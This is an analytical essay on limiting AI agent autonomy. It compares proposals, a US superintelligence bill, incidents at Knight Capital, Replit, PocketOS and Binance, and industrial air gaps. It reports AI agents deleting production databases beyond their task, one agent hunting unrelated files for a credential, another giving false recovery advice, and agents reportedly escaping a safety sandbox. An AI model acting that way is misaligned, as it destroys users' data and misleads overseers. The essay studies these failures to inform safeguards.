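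YouTube's recommendation software shows that an agent may need little access to have influence. According to Gwern, YouTube replaced software that predicted the next video a viewer would watch with software that learned from the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said the new software could "lead the users toward a different state". The software could only recommend videos, which viewers were free to ignore, so it was a tool by Karnofsky's standard, yet its training rewarded it for changing what viewers did. Gwern suspects the same of Google Maps, assuming that Google tests variations on drivers and keeps those that increase use.

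Language models have further blurred the distinction between tools and agents. They learned mostly by predicting existing text, which is a tool-like task, but turned out to be good at imitating agents. Until seeing GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, Gwern had thought the possibility of a tool developing its own planning was mostly theoretical. Anyone can now turn such a model into an agent with a short program that runs the commands the model writes. Whether a system is a tool therefore depends largely on what someone connects it to, and that person may work for a different company from the one that trained it.

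### Five levels of control

Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face accept that some autonomy is worth having and would forbid only the most extreme kind. Their February 2025 paper adapts a scale on which people hand over control one decision at a time. The table below applies the scale to the calendar assistant. A function in the table is a ready-made operation, such as sending an invitation.

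| Level | What the AI model decides | What people still decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does | Everything | Summarises a request for a meeting |
| Router | When to use a function | How each function works | Passes a request to the booking program or to a secretary |
| Tool call | How to use a function | What the functions do | Fills in the time and the guests |
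| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when, how and for how long | What functions exist | Checks diaries, books a room, invites guests and stops |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code | Nothing | Writes and runs a program that rearranges everyone's week |

At the lower four levels, developers control all the code that the agent can use, so they can read through it, remove a function that worries them or block contact with outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at agents that can create and run new code. They argue that developers then lose this protection, because the agent can cause breaches that no developer foresaw. For example, a calendar agent with twelve functions can do only what those functions allow, but an agent that writes its own programs has no fixed list of functions.

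The line is still less sharp than it looks in the table. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that harmless operations can combine into harmful ones. An agent with approved functions for reading diaries and sending email can tell the whole office about a colleague's hospital appointment.

The scale also doesn't account for what the functions can access. A tool-calling system that can delete a company's customer records can do more damage than a fully autonomous agent confined to a sandbox with a copy of one folder. Under the access claim, the tool-calling system would be more dangerous, but the paper's scale puts it two levels lower.

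To support the ban, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They sorted the benefits and harms under fourteen values and judged how each changes as autonomy rises. In their judgment, risks to privacy, safety and security grow. Efficiency can improve or worsen, because an accurate agent saves more time and an inaccurate one leaves a longer chain of errors for someone to fix. These judgments are sensible, but the paper does not measure how often systems at each level of autonomy cause harm.

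The closing example is a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. The example is a good argument for human checks, but an odd one for this scale of autonomy. A computer that only reports missiles would be a simple processor, the least autonomous level, and its mistake was so dangerous because bomber crews were ready to act on the report.

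### Is there no clear benefit?

Mitchell and colleagues write that they find "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents". If the last row of the table defines full autonomy, the coding agents of 2026 are a counterexample. They write and run new code every day, and running it is a large part of their value. When a coding assistant can't run code, a person has to run it and paste any error message back. An agent with execute access can repeat that loop fifty times while the person is at lunch. This is a small, everyday example of Gwern's point about learning by acting.

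GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% earlier in the year. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI used in research. METR reached these conclusions after three months embedded at Anthropic, according to Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

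Faster AI research is an ambiguous benefit. GovAI presents it as a possible route to an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months and governments struggle to keep up. Someone who fears that outcome could count these numbers among the harms. But the same abilities also fix faults in hospital software and payroll systems, which seems clearly beneficial.

In their introduction, Mitchell and colleagues define fully autonomous agents as systems that write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", a phrase missing from their table of levels. If a sandbox counts as a predefined constraint, most coding agents are only semi-autonomous when they run in one, and Mitchell and colleagues don't object to semi-autonomous agents. Their statement about benefits could then still be true, but their ban would cover far fewer systems than the paper's title suggests.

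There is a good case for counting the sandbox, because someone sets it up beforehand and it limits the agent no matter what program the agent writes. It also restores much of the protection that Mitchell and colleagues attribute to the lower levels, since developers who cannot foresee the code can still block communication with outsiders. The argument against counting it is that people can't tell from a sandbox what the program inside is doing. Mitchell and colleagues want people to be able to say no when a system departs from human goals, and a sandbox doesn't give them a specific point at which to do so.

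How well a sandbox limits an agent depends largely on what access the agent has to systems outside it. If a developer gives an agent a copy of a shop's website in a sandbox with no network connection, the agent can ruin only the copy, which the developer can replace. If the developer then adds a password for the shop's live order database so that the agent can test with real orders, the sandbox no longer constrains what happens to those orders. A reasonable rule would count a limit only if it holds for every program the agent might write and the agent has no permission to change it. Under that rule, the sandbox would stop counting as a limit on the orders once the agent had the password, because the agent could write a program that alters them.

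A limit on autonomy that looks adequate in its design can still fail in practice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident, made public in July 2026, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a closed safety exercise and broke into another company's systems. That company was Hugging Face, where Mitchell and colleagues had written their paper. A sandbox is therefore better evidence of semi-autonomy when someone has tested it against the agent it is meant to contain and retests it when a more capable model arrives.

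### Other places to draw the line

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) define "fully autonomous" differently. On their scale, a level 1 system achieves objectives that people set, a level 2 system adapts to changes around it, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. They call AI fully autonomous when it is at level 3 and has no responsible human oversight. A coding agent that a programmer has asked to repair a fault would normally be at level 2, whether or not it runs in a sandbox. This definition avoids the difficulty about useful code, but it doesn't cover ordinary accidents in which an agent pursues exactly the task it received and breaks something on the way. Adewumi and colleagues seem aware of the gap, since they consider autonomous weapons an existential threat at level 2 if nobody oversees them.

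In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and that people should build powerful tools that lack at least one of them. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent but narrow, and a driverless taxi is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre would enforce this limit partly by restricting the computing power that developers may use and partly by making them liable for more of the harm their systems cause.

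Restricting only AI that is autonomous, general and intelligent all at once would preserve a great deal of useful AI while targeting systems that could replace people in general. The weakness is that a chatbot that is already general and intelligent needs only a short program and some passwords to become autonomous as well. The rule would therefore have to restrict customers as well as developers, or else limit the chatbot's intelligence, which is presumably why Aguirre wants to limit computing power. It would also allow a mediocre agent with broad permissions.

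Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, argues that people should keep control of physical infrastructure. Under this rule, an AI system could write software all day as long as people ran the power stations, factories and water supply. Companies would give up much less than under a ban on agents, so the cost objection is weaker. People would also keep control of what a hostile system would need to survive without them, and of what they would need to switch it off.

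However, a great deal can go wrong without any machinery. A hospital that loses its patient records is in serious trouble even if the boilers work. The boundary is also hard to draw because computers run the machinery, a problem that official guidance on AI in industrial plants has begun to address. And people could operate every switch themselves but follow an AI system's advice about when to press it, so Lee's rule is a better defence against a takeover than against gradual disempowerment.

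These proposals disagree most clearly about particular systems.

| Invented system | Karnofsky's tool AI | Mitchell and colleagues | Aguirre | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser that recommends who should get a home | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Mediocre email assistant with a function for bulk deletion | Does not fit | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Highly capable coding agent in a sandbox | Does not fit | Fits if the sandbox counts as a constraint | Probably does not fit | Fits |
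| Narrow agent that runs a power station through fixed functions | Does not fit | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |

A system very like the email assistant emptied Summer Yue's inbox. Of the four proposals, only tool AI would have ruled it out, but tool AI would also rule out nearly everything that people buy agents to do. A rule about permissions could be much less restrictive. The assistant could keep its other functions if the mail server, which the assistant does not control, held bulk deletions for a day before carrying them out. None of the four proposals would exclude the housing adviser, although Kulveit and colleagues would worry about it.

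### The Sanders-Casar bill

American legislators have mostly sought to limit what AI is able to do. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), which would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that the term covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or has the capabilities to "plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". Gradual disempowerment would fall outside the second part of that definition because it does not require any system to plan anything.

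The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Any one of the six it lists is enough. According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. The first characteristic is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: deceiving humans, modifying its own functions, and helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

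Autonomous operation is not among those five, though it does appear in the sponsors' case for the bill. Sen. Bernie Sanders asked in an interview with the Associated Press whether people really want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". An earlier announcement from his office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also gave subverting shutdown commands as an example of an ability to prohibit. Subverting shutdown is a way of resisting control, which is different from working without supervision, because an agent can run unattended for a week and still stop when told to.

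A separate 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, does single out autonomy. It would create a federal programme to assess advanced AI. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the programme must consider systems that can operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. This is close to Aguirre's combination, but the bill would have officials assess such systems before anyone decided whether to forbid them.

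Because the traits listed in the Sanders-Casar bill are abilities, isolating a model would apparently not exempt its developer. It would be illegal to possess a model that could automate AI research, even on an air-gapped computer in a locked room. Meanwhile, an agent with none of the listed abilities could hold the passwords to every database in a company. To the first objection, the sponsors could reply that a barrier protects people only until it fails or someone removes it, which was a plausible fear after the summer's incidents. The second objection is harder to answer, but the bill is about catastrophe and was not meant to prevent ordinary accidents.

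Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the list would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", which are two of the forbidden traits. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems. That may be true of weaker ones, but if the sponsors' description is right, it is difficult to see how the leading companies' current models could remain legal. The word "capacity" makes it harder still for them to comply, since it covers anything a system could do, whoever uses it.

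The rest of the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and obtain approval before releasing it. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty." Reason notes that the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

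Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it has not become law and has little chance in the present Republican-controlled Congress. Cappelletti points out that members have struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Trump opposes tighter control and describes AI as a race that the United States must win. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

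In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, which would stop AI companies from letting AI build better AI and might attract some Republicans. It would be narrower than the September bill, but it would apply to the work where autonomous coding agents have so far been most valuable to their makers.

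## Damage done with ordinary write access: Knight Capital, Replit, PocketOS and Binance

The Sanders-Casar bill would not apply to a weak AI system that holds the passwords to a company's databases. According to the access claim, such a system can still do serious damage, and four incidents test that claim. In two of them, coding agents deleted databases that businesses were using. In another, thieves used a company's internal AI tool to help carry out what may be the largest financial theft ever. The earliest incident is the clearest test because it involved no AI, so the program's intelligence can't explain the damage.

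### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. It could trade with Knight's money without needing approval for each order, although it could not plan or learn and had no other function.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the published findings of the US securities regulator, the SEC, traces the loss to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function of SMARS called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, for a New York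 Stock Exchange scheme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg on.

In the last days of July a technician copied the new code to the servers but missed one of the eight. No second person checked the work. When trading began on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept buying and selling for customer orders it had already filled. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

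People had several chances to stop the faulty trading. Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw an enormous position building up in one account, but their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers tried to repair SMARS while it was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

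That account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The SEC's figures allow a rough estimate of how much money a cut-off would have saved. The estimate assumes that the unwanted positions, which totaled $6.65 billion, grew at a steady rate and that Knight would have lost the same 7% of whatever it had accumulated by the cut-off.

| Automatic cut-off | Time to reach it | Approximate loss |
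|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Under 1 second | $140,000 |
| $20 million | 8 seconds | $1.4 million |
| $200 million | 81 seconds | $14 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

Small positions are easier to sell than large ones, so the true savings would probably have been greater. A cut-off at $2 million might have interrupted legitimate business, because the account collected positions from several sources. But a cut-off at $200 million would still have avoided about 97% of the loss.

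Cost explains little in Knight's case. One of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, so the firm knew how to build one and could afford it. A federal rule also required brokers to have controls that block orders above a preset limit. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm obeyed the rule, but they had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

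The SEC also observed that a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented the episode, but a cut-off works whatever the mistake, including those a double-check would miss. Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses in others.

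### Replit, 2025

Replit runs an online service where customers build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry forum SaaStr, was nine days into a trial of the service, building a web application around a database of business contacts. The database held records for 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to The Greek Courier (2025). Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. When he came back, the agent had deleted the production database.

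Lemkin posted screenshots of the exchange that followed. The agent acknowledged that he had told it to show him every proposed change first, and SFist (2025) quoted it as saying that it had "panicked". Tom's Hardware reported that when asked to rate the disaster, it answered 95 out of 100. These messages are weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked for an explanation will produce a plausible one whether or not it matches what happened inside the system.

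The agent's account of the damage was also wrong. It told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rollback, the service's function for returning a project to an earlier state. Lemkin did recover the data, but accounts differ on how. Fortune (2025) reported that he did it manually, while Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback worked. A customer who believed the agent might have given up on recovery and lost the data permanently.

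Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. He also said that backups existed, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. He explained that an agent working "in development" had deleted data from the production database. Replit's main remedy was to separate the development and production databases automatically, so that an agent building or testing software would work on its own copy of the data. Fortune also listed improvements to rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change live code.

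A code freeze that exists only as an instruction leaves every permission in place. Separate databases for development and production remove the AI's permission to change live data during development. Replit began introducing them within days, and developers lose only the convenience of working directly on live data. Rollback is a useful second defence, but as The Stack explained, it returns the whole project to an earlier point, so the customer also loses any good work done since.

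### PocketOS, 2026

PocketOS sells software to car rental firms, which use it for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, according to Botcrawl. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and its backups in 9 seconds. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

PC Gamer quoted Crane as saying that the agent was doing a routine task in the "staging environment", a test copy of the system, so PocketOS already had the kind of separation between test and live systems that Replit had introduced the summer before. The agent ran into a login problem there. By Crane's account, it searched files unrelated to its task and found a token (a password used by programs) for PocketOS's account with the cloud provider Railway. It used the token to delete a storage volume that held both the live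 data and the recent backups.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised some caution about the details, because some of them come from the chatbot's own explanation. It also reported that PocketOS had not realised the token allowed anything so drastic. Early reports, including OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), listed significant data loss, but PocketOS eventually recovered the data with Railway's help. The lasting harm was the outage, which left rental firms without their booking system for 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

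Crane blamed both the agent and Railway, whose system had erased the backups along with the database, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. He argued in Information Age that such failures are "not only possible but inevitable" while AI companies connect agents to infrastructure without checking that the connections are safe. Others put more of the blame on PocketOS. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* said the firm had given an agent production-level access, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation also pointed to that decision.

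The agent could do about as much damage whether PocketOS gave it this access or it found the access itself. Any password that an agent can read is part of its access, even if nobody meant it to be. The distinction matters more for prevention, because a company that listed only the permissions it had granted on purpose would have missed the one the agent used to do the damage.

Several simple safeguards would have prevented or limited the loss. A token that could not delete storage would have prevented it. Backups in a separate account, under a different password, would have reduced it to a short interruption. Railway could also have kept deleted volumes for a few days before erasing them, which would have used only some extra disk space. Human supervision would have helped much less, because nobody can read a command, understand it and interrupt it in nine seconds. Another approach is to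 keep such tokens out of the agent's reach, which is one purpose of the sandboxes some companies now build into their coding products.

### Binance, 2026

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, runs a service that authorises transfers out of its digital wallets. A few engineers had direct access to those wallets. On 29 October 2026 attackers reached the service and took about $6.34 billion. The first withdrawals, from five wallets connected to the internet, took four minutes, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*. Money was still leaving nearly four hours later.

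Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reported that the exchange and its partners froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Binance said it lost time because it had to work out how to revoke access and authorisations during the theft. Knight's engineers had faced much the same problem fourteen years earlier. Binance promised in its *Security Incident Update* to cover all losses from its own funds. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it.

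Nine days before the theft, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to extend their control inside the company. Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that this was the only new element. Attackers had been using AI for years, but in Segal's view it was new for them to use the victim's own AI for their purposes. He said of the other steps that "none of it required a model". Segal thinks most security experts since 2023 have focused on what hackers can do with AI models and neglected what hackers can do with the AI tools that companies give their staff.

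Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, drew the more familiar lesson that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now," in a remark to Yahoo Finance carried by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). That may well be true in general, but Binance's own account gives it little support in this case, and Segal's reading fits the published facts better. As Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) points out, the account does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft.

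It is still hard to say how much the AI tool mattered, because the attackers might have achieved the same result without it. They were patient and had already got into the company by other means, and Binance says it stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026.

The permissions behind the tool may have mattered more than the tool. In late November the co-chief executive, Yi He, said Binance had loosened some staff permissions during its AI push that year and was now tightening them, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports that Yi He tentatively linked the theft to overly broad access the company granted while introducing internal AI tools, though the final technical cause remains unknown.

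If that link holds up, Binance is the best example so far of the cost objection. It set rules to keep departments' access separate after a breach in 2019, later relaxed some of its controls to get more out of AI, and restored them within a month of losing several billion dollars. The cost objection predicts the relaxation well, but the reversal suggests that companies will accept the inconvenience of isolation, at least for a while, once they have seen what can happen without it.

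A cap on withdrawals would have limited the loss however the attackers got in. Suppose a separate system had blocked withdrawals from the wallets beyond a total of $200 million an hour (an invented figure) unless someone outside the engineering team approved them. Four hours of theft would then have cost at most $800 million, about an eighth of the actual amount. On busy days some large customers would have had to wait for their money. The cap would also have needed its own passwords, since attackers who could authorise transfers might otherwise have raised it.

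Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity, but he mainly advises that staff run unvetted outside code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer they can delete afterwards. He says this costs nothing, though it does take employees a little time and patience. Training people to be careful is less dependable. When Binance tested its staff with simulated attacks after the theft, seven still failed.

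### The ordinary-failure objection

Many engineers would say that these incidents have little to do with AI. Each company made a mistake with permissions, backups or limits that the industry has understood for decades.

| Case | Ordinary fault | Ordinary remedy | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | No enforced limit on trading | Automatic cut-off | Nothing |
| Replit | Development work could change live data | Separate databases | Deleted the data during a freeze and gave false advice about recovery |
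| PocketOS | Over-powerful token, backups stored with the data | Narrow token, backups elsewhere | Searched for a way past an error and found the token |
| Binance | Access probably too broad, no prepared way to revoke it | Narrower access, cap on withdrawals | Gave the attackers more reach inside the company |

People also make these mistakes on their own. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts programming projects, deleted data from the live database server while meaning to clear a different one. Several of GitLab's backup methods were not working, and it permanently lost about six hours of customers' changes, a worse outcome for the data than at either Replit or PocketOS. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Universidad de Alicante blog post that reprints a commentary on the Replit case, calls that incident "not a catastrophic software failure". It describes the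 bigger concern as amateur programmers overestimating what agents can do.

The objection is largely right about causes and remedies, and it refutes headlines about agents "going rogue". But journalists cover a deleted database because an AI agent deleted it, so a handful of famous cases also cannot show whether agents make such mistakes more often than employees do.

The objection that PocketOS was really a permissions problem more or less restates the access claim, since it implies that permissions made a modest system dangerous. Knight's program had no intelligence, and it lost far more money than the two coding agents combined.

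The objection also depends on companies applying the ordinary remedies. Knight did not, even though a federal rule required it to. In August 2026, two months before the theft, Binance launched a product that lets AI agents trade on customers' accounts. According to OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), it has no built-in loss limits and leaves customers to set their own by confining the agent to a subaccount. A subaccount is a good barrier, but customers can let agents trade without the protection that Knight lacked in 2012.

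### What an agent adds

An agent can take actions that nobody planned. SMARS could do enormous harm, but only by sending orders to exchanges, and a programmer who read its code carefully enough could have predicted the fault. Reading PocketOS's code would not have revealed that a routine task would end in the deletion of the company's data. An old token in a file poses no risk if a program never opens the file, but an agent may open it and use the token. A company that uses an agent therefore has to consider every credential within the agent's reach, including forgotten ones.

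The most important difference between an agent and an ordinary script is probably that the agent looks for a way round an obstacle. When a script has the wrong password, it prints an error message and stops. Many systems are safer than their permissions suggest because programs stop so easily, although nobody designed this as a protection. People pay for agents largely because they keep going. An agent that stopped at every login problem would have spared PocketOS, but it would also have been much less useful, and its customers would soon have looked for one that carried on. The better remedy is to let the agent keep trying where it can't do much harm.

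The agent shortens the time leading up to a deletion. An employee in the same position would have had to find the token, work out what it was for and look up the command. That might have taken half an hour, with several opportunities to have doubts or ask a colleague. The deletion command itself runs just as fast when a person types it, and conventional software can also act quickly, as Knight's servers did in 2012 when they made about 1,500 trades a second.

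Agents also complicate recovery after an accident because their explanations can be wrong. A failed script usually leaves an accurate error message, but the Replit agent confidently gave its user false advice about whether he could recover his data. A company should therefore treat an agent's explanation as a guess and rely on logs and backups that the agent cannot alter.

AI makes the least difference in the Binance case. Attackers have long taken over administrative software to use its permissions, and an AI tool is in some ways another such program. It may be a more attractive target, since companies tend to give a general-purpose assistant wider access than a single-purpose program.

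### How much worse the losses could have been

None of these incidents came close to causing large-scale death or permanent damage to society. Knight's was the most dangerous to the wider economy. In 37 stocks, its accidental trades made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. The SEC warned that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". But much of Knight's loss was other traders' gain, and the damage stopped once the firm stopped sending orders. By the following July, Knight's parent company had combined with another trading firm. If several large brokers had been running the same faulty program that morning, the exchanges might have had to close. That would have been a serious financial crisis, but one that governments know how to handle.

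Replit's customer and PocketOS got their data back because copies survived. Without them, PocketOS might have gone out of business and its customers would have had a miserable few months. The same agent with the same kind of token could do much more harm at a hospital, where staff need patients' records to treat them safely. An accident that spreads across many organisations is worse. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and made hospitals postpone operations. No AI agent was involved. The damage spread so widely because many organisations had given CrowdStrike's software deep access to their machines. Even so, engineers restored most of the computers within days.

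The money stolen from Binance could do harm well beyond the exchange. Greig reports that investigators from the United Nations and several countries say North Korea has spent much of its stolen cryptocurrency on ballistic missile programmes. If the Binance money were spent that way, people would supply the plan and the weapons, and the AI tool would have only a small, indirect part in any disaster.

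The cases therefore strongly support the access claim if "dangerous" means able to ruin a company, but only weakly if it means able to cause a catastrophe. An accident would be catastrophic only if it struck many organisations at once or damaged something people cannot quickly restore. All four systems handled either data, which people can restore from a copy, or money, which they can freeze or repay. An agent connected to a power station or a waterworks could damage equipment that takes months to replace, leaving people without electricity or clean water in the meantime.

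## Air gaps in industrial control systems

Power stations, waterworks and factories depend on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. Their owners were isolating these computers long before anyone worried about AI agents, so industry has the longest record of isolation's benefits and drawbacks.

### Why plants stood alone

Early industrial control systems were isolated by default. Programmable controllers, the small industrial computers that open valves and start motors, entered factories from about 1970, when there was hardly any outside network to join. Engineers built them to run for decades and to carry out any properly formed command. Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that many controllers still use, has no way in its original form to check who sent a command. This was reasonable while only people on site could send one.

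Industrial control systems are hard to modernise. Restarting a refinery can take days, so owners put off changes that an office would make overnight. Sean McGurk, who directed the US Department of Homeland Security's national cybersecurity centre, told Congress in 2011 that many control systems were 10, 20 or 30 years old and could not take new security software (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Cybersecurity*, 2011). Their owners had to enclose them in a protected area or find some other way to reduce the risk.

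McGurk also described the 2007 Aurora experiment, which showed that digital commands could physically destroy large rotating machines that take years to repair or replace. PocketOS had a backup of its database, but a power company cannot restore a destroyed generator from a copy.

### What connected them

Suppose a water company has a treatment works and twelve pumping stations, none of them on a network. Managers want to know how much electricity the pumps use, and a link to the office would save someone from copying down meter readings. The pumps' manufacturer offers remote maintenance, which lets an engineer abroad diagnose a fault in an hour instead of flying in. Software suppliers publish their updates online.

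The largest saving from connecting stations is in staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a station around the clock takes about five employees, and twelve stations need 60. If the company links the stations to a central control room with two people on duty, it needs ten. An air gap would therefore cost this company 50 salaries a year.

A company can lose its air gap without ever deciding to give it up, because each new link is sensible on its own. A manager who approved a link for electricity reports one year may not know about the maintenance link that a colleague approved in another.

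### Counting the connections

Sean McGurk of the US Department of Homeland Security told Congress that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, the department's teams had never found a control network separate from the business network. They found 11 direct connections between the two on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

These figures are old, and a connection can run through a firewall that blocks almost everything, so the 11 connections were not necessarily all easy to get through. The sample was also not random. Companies volunteered for the assessments, and one with an air gap may have seen less reason to ask for help. But this selection effect would have to be very strong to produce no exceptions. If even one in twenty of the companies that asked had been fully separate, the chance of finding none in 200 visits would be less than 1 in 25,000.

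Many owners apparently believed their control systems were isolated. Cisco's *HAVEX Proves Again That the Airgap Is a Myth* reports that people who managed these systems almost always said they didn't need cybersecurity because the systems were physically separate from the internet. Cisco sells network security equipment and so had an interest in saying this, but its account is consistent with McGurk's numbers.

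An owner without a full list of its devices cannot tell which of them are isolated, and some owners still lack one. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reported that US government auditors checked 22 civilian agencies and found that only seven had fully complied with a White House requirement to list their networked operational technology and similar devices by September 2024. The 22 agencies use more than 8,000 buildings, including hospitals and laboratories.

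### Is the air gap a myth?

Eric Byres, a control engineer, was a persistent critic of the air gap. Automation World's *Air Gaps Won't Protect Your Operations* (2013) covered a talk in which Byres, then chief technology officer of Tofino Security, told plant managers that cutting their operations off from the outside world was impractical and the idea a myth, because people always find another way to move data.

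Byres reasoned that a modern plant needs a constant supply of information. A consultant corrects a fault in the control program, a supplier fixes the software that displays the manuals, and the laboratory sends a better recipe. Without a network connection, employees carry the files in by hand, which is harder to monitor. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, had already shown that an air gap could fail. It reached control computers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection and damaged centrifuges there.

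By then much of the industry agreed with Byres. In 2011 Siemens had advised owners of one of its controllers to consider an air gap, but it removed the advice within months. In *SCADA Security*, Byres quoted the security researcher Paul Ferguson's view that physically separating networks is not feasible in practice, and described a search of several hours that found no security bloggers who supported air gaps. The search is weak evidence because the searcher had already taken a side, and Tofino sold industrial firewalls, which a plant with a real air gap would have less reason to buy. McGurk is a more reliable source because he had nothing to sell.

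Byres made two concessions that narrow the dispute considerably. The first was that the control systems of nuclear reactors might really have air gaps, which suggests that owners can maintain them when an accident would be terrible enough. The second, a clarification in *SCADA Air Gaps*, was that technologies for separating networks are valuable when a plant combines them with other defences, and that the "myth" is the belief that a control system is completely isolated. An engineer could accept all of this and still want as few connections as possible.

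### What partial separation can do

Segmentation divides a network into zones and controls the traffic between them. If the water company puts its office and each pumping station in separate zones, an intruder who gets into the office email cannot reach the pumps, and an intruder in one station cannot reach the other eleven. The zones are still connected, but the company knows where the connections are and can monitor them.

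A one-way data link is stricter. In a common design, the plant's end of an optical fibre has a light source and the office's end has only a detector, so readings can leave the plant but nothing can come back along the fibre, even if an intruder has stolen passwords. The office's computers cannot confirm that a message has arrived, so the plant may have to send everything twice. The manufacturer can watch a failing pump from abroad but cannot adjust it. Updates still have to get in by another route, so Byres's problem remains, though it arises perhaps four times a year instead of every day.

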